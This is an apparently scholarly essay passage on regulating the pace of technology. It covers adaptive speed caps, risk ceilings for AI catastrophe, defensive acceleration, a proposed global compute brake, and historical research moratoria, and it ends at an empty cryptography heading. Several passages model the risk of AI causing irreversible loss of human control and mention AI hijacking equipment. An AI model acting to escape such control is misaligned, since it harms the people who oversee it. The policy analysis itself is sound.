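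The long delays depend heavily on the assumption that the new technology is initially no better than the old one, so early adopters gain almost nothing. If the new technology were 20 percent better from the start, the first sectors in the slower-growth case should adopt it after about 3 years instead of 18.

A more serious weakness is the assumption that society learns at the same rate however many people use the technology and however hard anyone looks for harm. People learned very little from forty years of using leaded petrol without much alarm, because hardly anyone independent was measuring its effects. Waiting can fail even when everyone acts in good faith, as with CFCs. If a regulator in 1930 had followed the first row of the table, the last sectors would have adopted CFCs in 1973, the year before Molina and Rowland published their warning.

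If people learn about harms mainly by using a technology, a slower rollout also delays the discovery of its faults. Gans (2024) finds that this can favour faster adoption of AI, so that harms are found sooner and regulators can respond. He also points out that uncertainty about future rules is itself harmful, citing research in which patenting of medical implants fell by 35 percent after an extension of product liability law became possible.

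### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model both ways of learning together. A firm decides in each period how far to scale up a technology, such as an AI system, and can't scale it back down. The technology is either good or bad for society, and a larger scale increases the benefit or the harm. The firm can learn which it is by doing, which means scaling up at the risk of going too far, or by waiting at the present scale, which postpones any benefits. The model also allows for harms that appear only after many people have used a technology for a long time, as with leaded petrol.

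A firm may go ahead with a technology whose expected harm to society exceeds its expected benefit, because the firm bears too little of the harm or receives too much of the gain. Suppose a technology has a 40 percent chance of benefiting society by 100 and a 60 percent chance of harming it by 100. Going ahead gives society an expected loss of 20 (0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100). A firm that receives the whole gain but bears only a fifth of the harm has an expected gain of 28 (0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 20), so it goes ahead.

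Koh and Sanguanmoo propose a cap that the regulator revises in every period. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose for the technology if it ran the firm itself, given what it knows today and the possibility that it will learn more later. For example, it might allow a million users this year and plan to allow ten million next year, but stay at one million if worrying reports arrive. The firm can always go more slowly, and it pays no tax as long as it stays under the cap.

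Their first theorem is that no other rule, including any tax, gives society a better worst-case guarantee, whatever private information the firm has and however skewed its incentives are within the limits of the model. The proof has two parts. If the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, the regulator can't do better than choose the path itself, and the cap produces that path. If the firm knows more, it might stop below the cap. But the firm is always at least as keen to expand as society is, so anything that makes it hold back would also justify society holding back. The firm's restraint therefore never leaves society worse off than the regulator's own path.

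According to the second theorem, which assumes a finite number of possible scales, the adaptive cap is the only rule that has this guarantee and that the regulator would never want to abandon later. This matters because a firm can plan around a rule it expects the regulator to abandon. The regulator would eventually prefer to change some other rules, such as certain taxes on scales below the cap, and the firm could foresee this.

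Neither theorem shows that a cap is the best policy on average. A regulator who knew a lot about a particular firm might do better with a tax. The theorems also don't determine where to set the cap, which depends on the regulator's estimates of the benefits and dangers. If those estimates are badly wrong, the regulator will set a bad cap, and the guarantee will hold only relative to those estimates.

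The result also depends on the firm being keener than society to move fast, which isn't always true. A vaccine maker that keeps only the 2 percent of the benefit that Nordhaus estimated, but could be liable for half of any harm, will be too cautious, and a speed limit can't make it go faster. The model has only one firm, so it leaves out rivals abroad that the regulator can't control.

Koh and Sanguanmoo don't treat their theorems as a case for slowing AI now. In hindsight, they judge that a 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, because further scaling taught people a great deal without causing significant harm. Their model can also include the benefit of using extra time to fix problems, which depends on how quickly safety research progresses. They find this idea widespread among the leading AI companies, some of which have adopted their own waiting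 periods.

### When a slower pace prolongs the danger

Supporters of slower AI development often want to promise both a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe (here, an irreversible loss of human control) and a deadline that limits the delay so that a rival can't catch up. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks when a regulator can keep both promises, given that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk from AI.

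Gan's calibration uses judgments from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In it, AI developed at full speed takes 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly every mental task, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe along the way. A rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading developers stopped, so development can take at most 30 months. The computing power available to a developer doubles every six months. Half of it normally goes to making AI more capable, 5 percent to safety research and the rest to customers. At 5 percent, a month of safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later risk.

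The ceiling in this scenario is a hazard rate of about 4.9 percent a month, or 1.6 percent for each of three companies. Without any safety research, the final model would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger about 5.8 times. If developers used all their computing power for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole reduction would take 17.2 months, which is within the 30-month limit. But if the research were less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes (17.2/30), it would take more than 30 months, and no rule could keep both promises.

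One plan keeps both if research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. Developers spend the first year entirely on safety research, then follow their original schedule a year late. By then their computing power has quadrupled, so an eighth of it can do the work that half would have done a year earlier, and the rest can stay on safety. In the worst case, this leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years.

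Gan also compares six rules that a government might impose. The table shows, in percentage points, how each rule changes the 75 percent chance of catastrophe when safety research is as productive as assumed and when it is only a quarter as productive. Every rule except the safety floor causes a year's delay.

| Rule | What developers must do | Research as productive as assumed | Research a quarter as productive |
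| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute floors | Reserve minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research | −58.6 | −15.3 |
| Pause with safety | Stop capability research and use its computing power for safety | −54.8 | −20.8 |
| Safety floor | Move computing power from customers to safety research | −29.1 | −7.4 |
| Customer-only pause | Use all computing power to serve customers | −12.3 | −6.4 |
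| Risk ceiling | Slow down whenever the monthly risk would exceed a limit | −10.5 | +24.5 |
| Research lag | Use only older AI models to do AI research | −6.8 | +12.1 |

The ceiling can raise the total risk because developers who make little progress on safety have to slow down for a long time to stay under it. Their existing AI systems remain dangerous in the meantime, and this state risk accumulates. A hazard of 4.9 percent a month adds up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe over 30 months and 97 percent over 70. The research lag has a similar fault because it adds most of its delay near the end, when the existing models are most dangerous.

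Gan proves more generally that if safety research achieves nothing and existing models carry any state risk, permanently limiting the share of computing power for capability research raises the total risk, because developers spend longer at every level of capability. In the scenario, compute floors would raise it by 5.4 percentage points. A one-year pause at the start would still lower it by 4.7 points, because waiting with the early models is fairly safe and the computing power that builds up during the pause lets developers move through the dangerous later stages faster. A pause that began after about month 13 would raise the risk. Gan assumes that catching up quickly isn't dangerous in itself. If haste adds to transition risk, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow, even the early pause could raise the total risk.

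These numbers follow from the AI Futures Project's judgments, and Gan doesn't present them as estimates. In surveys, AI researchers give a median risk of 5 to 10 percent, far below 75 percent. Some results also depend on how Gan compares strong and weak safety research. The table keeps the full-speed risk at 75 percent in both columns, as if weaker research came with less dangerous models. If the models are equally dangerous and research is half as productive, the full-speed risk is 93.5 percent, and the original ceiling lowers it to 88.1 percent instead of raising it. If research is a quarter as productive, the ceiling raises the risk by either method, though by less than one percentage point if the models are equally dangerous.

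In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a society that waits keeps using a safe old technology, so the only loss is the delay in benefits. In Gan's model, developers who wait still have AI systems that may already be dangerous. A regulator therefore needs to know how risky the present systems are, as well as what risks the next ones might bring. It would have to measure the present risk every month to enforce a ceiling, and Gan assumes that outside assessors can do this.

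## Speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones

Governments and funders can also change the order in which technologies arrive. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) proposed holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less dangerous. He called this differential technological development. It aims to have a defence ready before the danger arrives, rather than to change the speed of all technological progress.

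Bostrom thought a ban probably couldn't stop people from developing a technology that could make a lot of money, and that a single breach could be fatal if, say, the technology was a tiny robot that copied itself in the wild. But people can influence how fast different technologies develop. In biology, he wanted more research into vaccines, drugs, protective gear and sensors, and he wanted biological weapons delayed as long as possible. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks this was too dismissive of bans. He writes that the locks on his house wouldn't stop a determined burglar but are still worth having.

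The order of past inventions was partly an accident. In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg sees no strong reason why people had to learn to cross oceans before inventing vaccines. If vaccines had come first, European sailors might not have set off the epidemics that killed so many people in the Americas.

### Ways to make a technology less dangerous

In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues wrote what they believed was the first full academic account of the idea. They distinguish technologies that increase a particular risk from safety, defensive and substitute technologies, which reduce it. For example, experiments that make an animal virus spread more easily between people increase the risk of a pandemic.

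A safety technology changes the dangerous technology itself. In the 1960s, engineers began adding locks to American nuclear weapons so that nobody could use them without a code. A defensive technology protects people from the danger without changing it, as a vaccine does. A substitute provides the same benefit with less risk, like the coolants that replaced CFCs.

Inventing a safety technology doesn't guarantee that people will use it. Sandberg, one of the paper's co-authors, notes that many in the armed forces resented the nuclear locks and may have set the codes to a row of zeros. Sandbrink and colleagues present their approach as one way to find policy options, which governments should then judge more broadly. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), keeps the approach but renames it.

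### Defensive accelerationism

Vitalik Buterin developed his own version of the idea in *My techno-optimism* (2023), his reply to Andreessen's manifesto. He agrees that technology has done enormous good and that even a decade's delay would do great harm. But he thinks direction matters as well as speed, and that companies seeking profit won't find the best direction by themselves. He argues that new technology often fixes the problems older technology caused, but only when people set out to fix them. He cites the ozone layer, which is recovering because governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels, which became cheap because decades of concern about the climate led governments and companies to pay for research.

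Buterin called his alternative d/acc, in which the *d* can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. Bostrom's 2002 paper lists surveillance among the technologies worth promoting, but Buterin distrusts plans that give a few people great power and hope they will use it well. He argues that good defences reduce the need for such power. For example, governments have less reason to punish those who spread a disease if people can make vaccines quickly, and police have less reason to invade people's privacy in search of hackers if software is secure.

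Buterin favours technologies in four areas. For physical safety, he wants infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains fail, such as the satellite internet that kept Ukraine connected during the war. Against disease, he wants clean indoor air, cheap tests, sewage monitoring and vaccines that people around the world can make locally. For computer security, he wants safer operating systems and cryptography that lets people prove a fact, such as their citizenship, without revealing who they are. To help people judge information, he supports prediction markets and Community Notes, a system on Twitter (now X) that favours corrections approved by users from across the political spectrum.

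In *d/acc* (2025), a follow-up essay, Buterin imagines these defences stopping a pandemic in 2042. Air filters slow the virus everywhere, and pocket testers beep when they detect it. About 60 percent of people respond by wearing a mask, or staying at home if they test positive, and the outbreak ends within two months.

As a rough example, suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and filtering halves that to 1.5. If 60 percent of people then cut the infections they cause by 60 percent, the figure falls to 1.5 × (1 − 0.36) = 0.96, and the outbreak shrinks. Without the filters, the same behaviour would only reduce it to 1.92, and the disease would keep spreading.

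Buterin also explains what he thinks goes wrong without each part of d/acc. Accelerating everything without favouring defence could create a world of constant danger, in which someone eventually takes permanent control by offering protection. If people put defence under central control, the central authority may itself be a danger, since several governments funded virus research that may have started the Covid pandemic. If people only try to slow technology down, whoever cheats most gets ahead.

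### A brake on computing power

One criticism of Buterin's 2023 essay, which he found especially compelling, is that building better defences might be enough if superintelligence were fifty years away, but if it is only a few years away, people also have to slow down dangerous technologies. In *d/acc*, he first proposes legal liability, which would let victims sue an AI system's users, the companies that offer it or its developers. He also suggests holding people liable if an AI hijacks their equipment, to give them a reason to secure it.

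If liability weren't enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment, such as when nearly superintelligent AI started doing things that risked a catastrophe. One way would be to build industrial AI hardware that stops working unless three international bodies, at least one of them independent of the military, sign a digital permit every week. The permit would work for every machine or none, so no government could exempt its own. Buterin prefers this to Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to halt AI data centres, according to *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call* (Basu, 2026).

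If a developer's computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, a 90 percent cut sets it back about 20 months, and a 99 percent cut about 40 months. AI capabilities would be set back less, because developers would keep their better algorithms. Buterin considers the brake a stopgap, since a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do now. The brake also fits poorly with his dislike of central power, because any one of the three bodies could stop most of the world's AI by refusing to sign.

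Koh and Sanguanmoo note that slowing a technology can also make its harms easier to fix, since those harms may be harder to remedy at a large scale.

### Choosing among pandemic projects

Suppose a health agency is considering three projects. A defence programme would look for new viruses in sewage and develop a vaccine that scientists could adapt to any of them within weeks. An AI design tool would improve the viruses doctors use to carry healthy genes into patients' cells. A self-spreading vaccine would pass from bat to bat, protecting whole colonies from diseases that might otherwise infect people.

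The agency must first classify the projects. The defence programme counts as protective. The design tool could help patients, but it could also help someone make a deadlier virus. The self-spreading vaccine is meant to protect people, but nobody could recall it after its release, so the agency should count it as increasing risk and look for a substitute. The agency might instead fund a vaccine that can't spread and leave it out in bait, as many countries already do against rabies in foxes.

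Sandberg also borrows three tests of whether a technical fix will work. The fix should act directly on the problem, people should agree on how to measure its success, and researchers should be able to build on something that already works. Vaccines usually pass all three. Sewage monitoring passes the last two but only partly passes the first, because it protects people only if officials act on its warnings.

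Next, the agency estimates who will gain access and when. Suppose that in eight years, 10,000 people will be able to use the design tool to make a dangerous virus, and that one in a million of them would release it in any given year. The yearly chance of a release is then about 1 percent. With present funding, the defence programme will be ready in 15 years. This leaves a gap of seven years, and the agency can compare ways to shorten it:

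| Decision | Threat arrives (year) | Defence arrives (year) | Gap | Chance of a release during the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change nothing | 8 | 15 | 7 years | 6.8% |
| Delay both by two years | 10 | 17 | 7 years | 6.8% |
| Delay only the design tool by two years | 10 | 15 | 5 years | 4.9% |
| Fund the defence programme | 8 | 11 | 3 years | 3.0% |
| Fund the defence programme and delay the tool | 10 | 11 | 1 year | 1.0% |

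If a release would kill 20 million people, funding the defence programme prevents about 760,000 deaths on average. The programme costs $5 billion, or roughly $6,500 per death prevented, which is very cheap by the standards of rich countries. Delaying only the design tool prevents about 380,000 deaths, but if the tool would lead to treatments that save 200,000 people a year, a two-year delay would also result in 400,000 deaths. The agency should fund the defence programme and let the tool go ahead, perhaps with limits on who can use its most dangerous features. If a release would kill 200 million people, the delay would prevent 3.8 million deaths and clearly be worthwhile.

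The table assumes that the defence works perfectly once it arrives. If it stopped only 80 percent of releases from becoming pandemics, a risk of 0.2 percent a year would remain for as long as people could make the virus. The gap would also be longer in poor countries if they had to wait for the vaccine. At the end of 2021, a year after the first Covid vaccinations, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

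### Telling defence from attack

Nielsen gives examples of technologies that well-informed people classify in opposite ways. The missile shield that Ronald Reagan proposed in the 1980s looks purely defensive, but a country that no longer fears retaliation has more reason to strike first. Even a vaccine could help an attacker who immunised their own side before releasing a disease. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin replies that "freedom" has unclear cases too and is still a useful idea. This is a good answer for a funder who can stick to clear cases such as better ventilation, but it doesn't help anyone decide about a technology as broad as AI.

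The mathematician John von Neumann raised a deeper objection in 1955, which Clancy quotes in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Von Neumann thought the parts of technology were so intertwined that people could not hold one back for long without stopping them all. He observed that attempts to separate military science from open science had lasted perhaps five years. But five years may be enough, because a defence only needs to arrive before the threat. In the pandemic example, delaying the design tool by five years would shrink the gap from seven years to two.

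People have also been bad at predicting how others will use a technology. When Havelock Ellis asked Hiram Maxim whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, Maxim answered that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his research on surfaces that don't reflect radar, because they saw no military reason to stop him. American engineers later used his research in their stealth bomber project.

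Sandberg thinks a danger is easier to predict when it follows from a technology's defining feature. Before anyone had built a nuclear bomb, physicists could tell that it would be far more destructive than an ordinary one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. A good decision may also not need a precise forecast. In the pandemic example, funding the defence programme would prevent about 730,000 deaths if the threat arrived four years earlier than expected, and about 590,000 if it arrived four years later. The money would be wasted on this threat only if the threat took more than 15 years to arrive, and even then the programme would help against natural diseases.

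People can label a technology protective or dangerous out of self-interest as well as by mistake. In 2002, Bostrom counted superintelligence among the technologies worth having early, because it could help with other dangers such as nanotechnology. By this reasoning, a company racing to build superintelligence could describe its work as protective. He also wrote that research helping attack and defence equally was an advantage if "countries we identify as responsible" did it, but every government would identify itself as responsible. Companies can also exaggerate the dangers of a rival's product. Canada banned margarine for most of the period from 1886 to 1949, largely because of lobbying by the dairy industry.

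In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guesses that each year of safety research reduces the risk from superintelligence by about one percentage point. Hurrying to build it is therefore worthwhile only if waiting a year would add more than one percentage point of other risks that superintelligence could remove. Natural disasters add only about 0.0001 percentage points a year, so the case for hurrying has to depend on dangerous technologies, and people could try to slow those down too.

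To address doubtful labels, Nielsen proposes that independent evaluators with different backgrounds regularly reassess each technology. They would also need to check that protective research is working, because Gan found that reserving computing power for safety research can raise the total risk if the research achieves almost nothing.

### Who pays for protection

Companies have good reason to invest in safety when customers can see the danger. After three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jet airliners, crashed in their first year, other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer planes. But few people will pay to prevent a pandemic, since those who don't pay get the same protection. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Nielsen (2023) objects that d/acc appeals mainly to developers' values and doesn't explain how to make protection more profitable. He thinks the makers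 of Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and that the world would be better off in the long run if they had earned ten times as much.

In *d/acc*, Buterin proposes improving how people fund projects that benefit everyone. In a scheme he calls deep funding, jurors decide which of two projects contributed more to a third, because people are better at such comparisons than at judging a project's value to humanity. AI models then extend the judgments to many more projects, and the models that best match the jurors get the most weight in the final result. This could divide a budget more sensibly but wouldn't enlarge it, and AI companies can spend far more on making their systems powerful.

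Sandberg points out that protective projects have an advantage because they need only one willing funder. If ten funders each have a 20 percent chance of recognising a good project, the chance that at least one pays for it is about 89 percent. But dangerous projects have the same advantage, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

Solar power is the most encouraging precedent. Governments supported it while it was too expensive to compete, and panels have become about 20 percent cheaper each time the total number sold has doubled. After ten doublings, the price is about 11 percent of what it was (0.8^10), and companies now need little persuading to build more. Air filters might follow a similar path. A vaccine against a virus that doesn't exist yet probably can't, because sales won't grow, so it depends on steady public funding. In August 2025, the US health department cancelled 22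 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million, although scientists can adapt such vaccines to new viruses unusually quickly.

### Early results, and dangers without a defence

In *d/acc*, Buterin reports progress on open-source vaccines, growing recognition of the value of clean indoor air, and a breakout year for prediction markets. These suggest that people are building and using defences, but they don't show how much safer anyone has become.

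Companies that sell custom DNA screen orders for dangerous genes, and Sandberg argued that they would need better methods than comparing orders with a list of known pathogens. In October 2025, researchers from Microsoft and elsewhere reported in *Science* that they had used AI to redesign dangerous proteins, and that screening software failed to catch many of the new versions. Software makers then updated their tools, which caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work. This is a clear success for differential development, because the researchers found the weakness and helped to fix it before publishing. But the remaining 3 percent could matter a great deal, and an attacker could still order from a company that doesn't screen.

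Nielsen's main worry about d/acc is that some dangers may have no defence. He calls them "recipes for ruin", meaning weapons that would be trivially easy to make and could destroy civilisation, like the easy nuclear bomb in Bostrom's thought experiment. He thinks d/acc is very sensible if no such recipes exist. Otherwise, better sensors and vaccines won't be enough, and the only protection he can see is for people never to discover the recipes.

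## What happened when research was paused or restricted

Scientists have occasionally agreed not to do dangerous research, and governments have sometimes stopped them from doing it by cutting off their funding. People have also held back technologies that probably would have saved lives.

| Case | Who asked for restraint | What they restricted | How long | What ended it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
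| Recombinant DNA | Leading molecular biologists | The experiments they thought most dangerous | July 1974 to February 1975 | A conference agreed on safety rules |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014 | US government | Federal money for work on three kinds of virus | October 2014 to December 2017 | A new review procedure |
| Gain-of-function research, 2025 | US government | Federal money for dangerous work on any pathogen | Since May 2025 | Still in force |
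| Mirror bacteria | 38 scientists | Creating the organism | Since December 2024 | Still in force |
| Golden Rice | Environmental groups and regulators | Field trials and planting | About two decades | Philippine approval in 2021, until a court revoked it in 2024 |
| Nuclear power | Protesters, regulators and some governments | New reactors, and in some countries old ones | Since the 1970s | Some governments have reversed course |
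| AI research on code-breaking | US National Security Agency, reportedly | Work at three AI companies | Since about October 2026 | Still in force in early December 2026 |

### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different organisms. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a kind of bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in rodents, and Berg postponed the experiment after other biologists asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), Mertz's plan led to a first safety conference in 1973. A cloning experiment by another of Berg's students, John Morrow, then made the technique look much more useful, which intensified the conflict between safety and commerce.

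In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. *Trust in Science*, an article comparing this episode with later debates on gene editing, says the first type could make bacteria resistant to antibiotics or able to produce toxins, and the second used DNA from tumour viruses and other animal viruses. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

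About 150 scientists, along with lawyers and 16 journalists, met the following February at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Most of the scientists agreed to resume work under strict rules, with stronger containment for riskier experiments. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines based on their recommendations. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) shows that the European Molecular Biology Organization also helped to shape the rules on both sides of the ocean.

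As far as anyone knows, this research has never caused an epidemic. NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978 as evidence accumulated that most of the experiments were safe. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to think the alarm had been foolish. But the moratorium itself did little harm. Human insulin made by bacteria reached patients in 1982, and if the moratorium delayed it by the full seven months, diabetics used insulin from pigs and cattle for that much longer. The guidelines probably did more harm, because they kept cancer researchers from cloning tumour virus DNA until the late 1970s.

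The scientists at Asilomar dealt with accidents but not biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force a month later. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) contrasts the meeting, which individual scientists organised, with the treaty, which states negotiated. The Soviet Union ratified the treaty and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, including work with genetic engineering. The treaty gave nobody the right to inspect Soviet laboratories, which published nothing about the weapons.

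NIH still uses a revised version of the 1976 guidelines. In August 2026 it proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biological hazards and remove paperwork for low-risk work (NIH, 2026).

### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily, often so that scientists can see which natural strains to worry about. In 2011, two teams reported that they had modified a deadly bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012, influenza researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

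The US government imposed its own pause in October 2014, a few months after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at a federal laboratory. It stopped funding experiments that might make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to people. About twenty projects stopped, and NIH soon let roughly half resume. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for risky proposals. That review covered only three projects in its first four years, so either very little research was dangerous or the officials who chose projects for review missed some.

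Experts disagreed widely about what the pause could have achieved. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the physician Thomas Inglesby estimated in 2014 that each year of such work in one laboratory had a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of starting a pandemic, or an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths. By that estimate, if the pause stopped the work of five laboratories for three years, it prevented between 30,000 and 21 million deaths on average. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the ferret studies, replied that with his own laboratory's precautions, a virus would escape and spread between people less than once in 33 billion years. By his estimate, the pause prevented essentially no deaths and stopped research on a real threat for three years. No later event has shown whose estimate was closer.

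President Trump ordered a new halt in May 2025 and required the existing rules to be replaced within 120 days. The White House approved the replacement more than a year later, on 20 July 2026. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH's director described it as the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. The policy was due to take effect in mid-November.

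Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026) explains that new American rules apply to any research with sufficiently dangerous consequences, while earlier ones applied to a limited list of pathogens. The government will no longer fund seven kinds of work, including making pathogens spread more easily and recreating extinct ones such as the 1918 influenza virus. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal life-science grants for up to five years, according to Huxiu's Chinese report *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The ban does not cover privately funded research, although officials will explore ways to include it, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

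A list of pathogens is easy to apply but can miss a danger nobody has thought of. A rule based on an experiment's consequences can cover that danger, but a scientist may not know in advance whether an experiment will break the rule. Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter rules, told reporters that the policy could prove too loose or too strict. The biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall expects it to discourage infectious-disease research in general.

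Officials suspended 40 projects in 2025. Huxiu reports that about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Those projects remain suspended. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, so if the research would eventually cut those deaths by 1 percent, each year of delay would mean more than 10,000 additional deaths. Nobody has shown that the suspended research would save that many lives, and its critics haven't shown that it could start a pandemic. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the government should pay for safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work.

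### Mirror bacteria

Many of life's molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, and living things generally use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such an organism and natural predators might be unable to eat it, so it could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. They asked everyone not to create one unless new evidence showed it would be safe. The biologist Kate Adamala, one of the 38, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave the project up.

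Nobody has made mirror life yet. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, thinks scientists might be able to make it in 10 to 30 years, so this is a rare case of researchers asking for restraint long before the dangerous work is possible. The American policy of July 2026 bars federal funding for that work. According to Huxiu, no government had yet passed a law against it, and scientists disagreed about whether to ban it at this stage.

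Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, finds that scientists broadly agree nobody should create mirror life, but that preventing it is harder than it sounds. Individual mirror molecules might make good medicines because the body could break them down more slowly, and chemists can produce many of them without a living mirror cell, so banning the organism would sacrifice little today. But progress with larger mirror molecules could also make a mirror cell easier to create, and the earlier the stage at which governments restrict this work, the more medicine they would give up.

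### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is genetically engineered to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds children and makes them more likely to die of infections. Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer announced the rice in 2000, and Greenpeace and other groups campaigned against it. Potrykus wrote in *Nature* in 2010 that regulation had delayed it by more than ten years. The Philippines approved it for farmers in 2021, but a court revoked the permit in April 2024 after opponents sued.

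The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (2014) that India had lost about 1.4 million years of life over the previous decade because of the delay in introducing Golden Rice. From the rice's expected benefits, they calculated that waiting was a rational choice only if the government valued the drawbacks at $199 million a year or more. Their method treats the delay as a government decision, which makes sense only if the rice was ready for farmers to grow.

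Golden rice probably wasn't ready for farmers to plant for much of that time. The first version contained so little beta-carotene that scientists at the company Syngenta produced a replacement in 2005 with up to 23 times as much. When Indian breeders crossed one of the newer lines with a popular local variety, the plants came out stunted, as Haritha Bollinedi and colleagues reported in 2017. The anthropologist Glenn Stone and the sociologist Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that problems like these, rather than activists, had kept the rice from Philippine farmers. If farmers could have planted a good variety for only the last three years of the decade Wesseler and Zilberman considered, the loss would be about 420,000 years of life instead of 1.4 million.

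The health benefit is also uncertain. Alexander Stein and colleagues estimated in 2006 that Golden Rice could save India between about 200,000 and 1.4 million healthy years of life annually, depending mainly on how many people ate it. Earlier trials had suggested that vitamin A capsules reduce child deaths by almost a quarter, but a trial of about a million Indian children, published in 2013, found a reduction of only 4 percent, which could have been due to chance.

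Supporters of Golden Rice can fairly answer that regulation contributed to its technical problems. Breeders had to grow the plants to find out which were stunted, and they couldn't do that outdoors without permits. In 2013, protesters destroyed one of the Philippine test plots. Even a small part of the estimated loss of life would mean thousands of children, and opponents have never shown that the rice harmed anyone.

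### Nuclear power

Orders for nuclear reactors collapsed in the United States during the 1970s, and several European countries later decided against nuclear power. Coal supplied much of the electricity instead, and coal smoke kills people every year even when plants run normally. The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths by replacing fossil fuels.

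In *Nuclear Power Learning and Deployment Rates* (2017), Peter Lang estimated how many more deaths nuclear power could have prevented if construction had kept accelerating and costs had kept falling as they did before the late 1960s and 1970s. In that scenario, reactors would have replaced up to 186,000 terawatt-hours of coal and gas power by 2015 and avoided up to 9.5 million deaths.

That works out at 51 deaths per terawatt-hour. Our World in Data uses about 25 for coal, based on European power stations, and at that rate the total would be under 4.7 million. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about whether the early growth would have continued. Few technologies sustain their early growth for half a century. Growth in American demand for electricity also slowed sharply after 1973, and high interest rates made any large power station expensive. Safety rules raised costs too, but Philip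 Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that they explained only part of the increase, and that poor productivity on building sites was a large factor. Lang's figure is therefore better read as an upper limit on the losses from all causes than as the number of deaths caused by regulation.

Germany is a cleaner comparison because its government closed working reactors soon after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data from power stations to estimate how the system would have run with the reactors still open. They found that coal and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power. In an early version of their paper, they estimated that the extra air pollution caused about 1,100 deaths a year. In the final version (2022), they estimated the total cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year.

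The World Health Organization expects up to 4,000 deaths among the people most exposed to radiation from the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. At 1,100 deaths a year from the closures, they would have saved lives overall only if Germany would otherwise have had an accident that bad every three or four years. Some critics put Chernobyl's eventual toll as high as 60,000. Even at that toll, Germany's 17 reactors would have had to cause such an accident about every 55 years, or once in every 900 or so years of reactor operation. The world's reactors had together run for more than 14,000 years with one accident on the scale of Chernobyl.

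Defenders of Germany's nuclear phase-out point out that the pollution was temporary, since German coal use has fallen a great deal. The coalition that first agreed to the phase-out also introduced subsidies that helped make solar panels cheap worldwide. Germany could have subsidised solar panels and kept its reactors, but the same politicians might not have done both.

### Cryptography in late 2026

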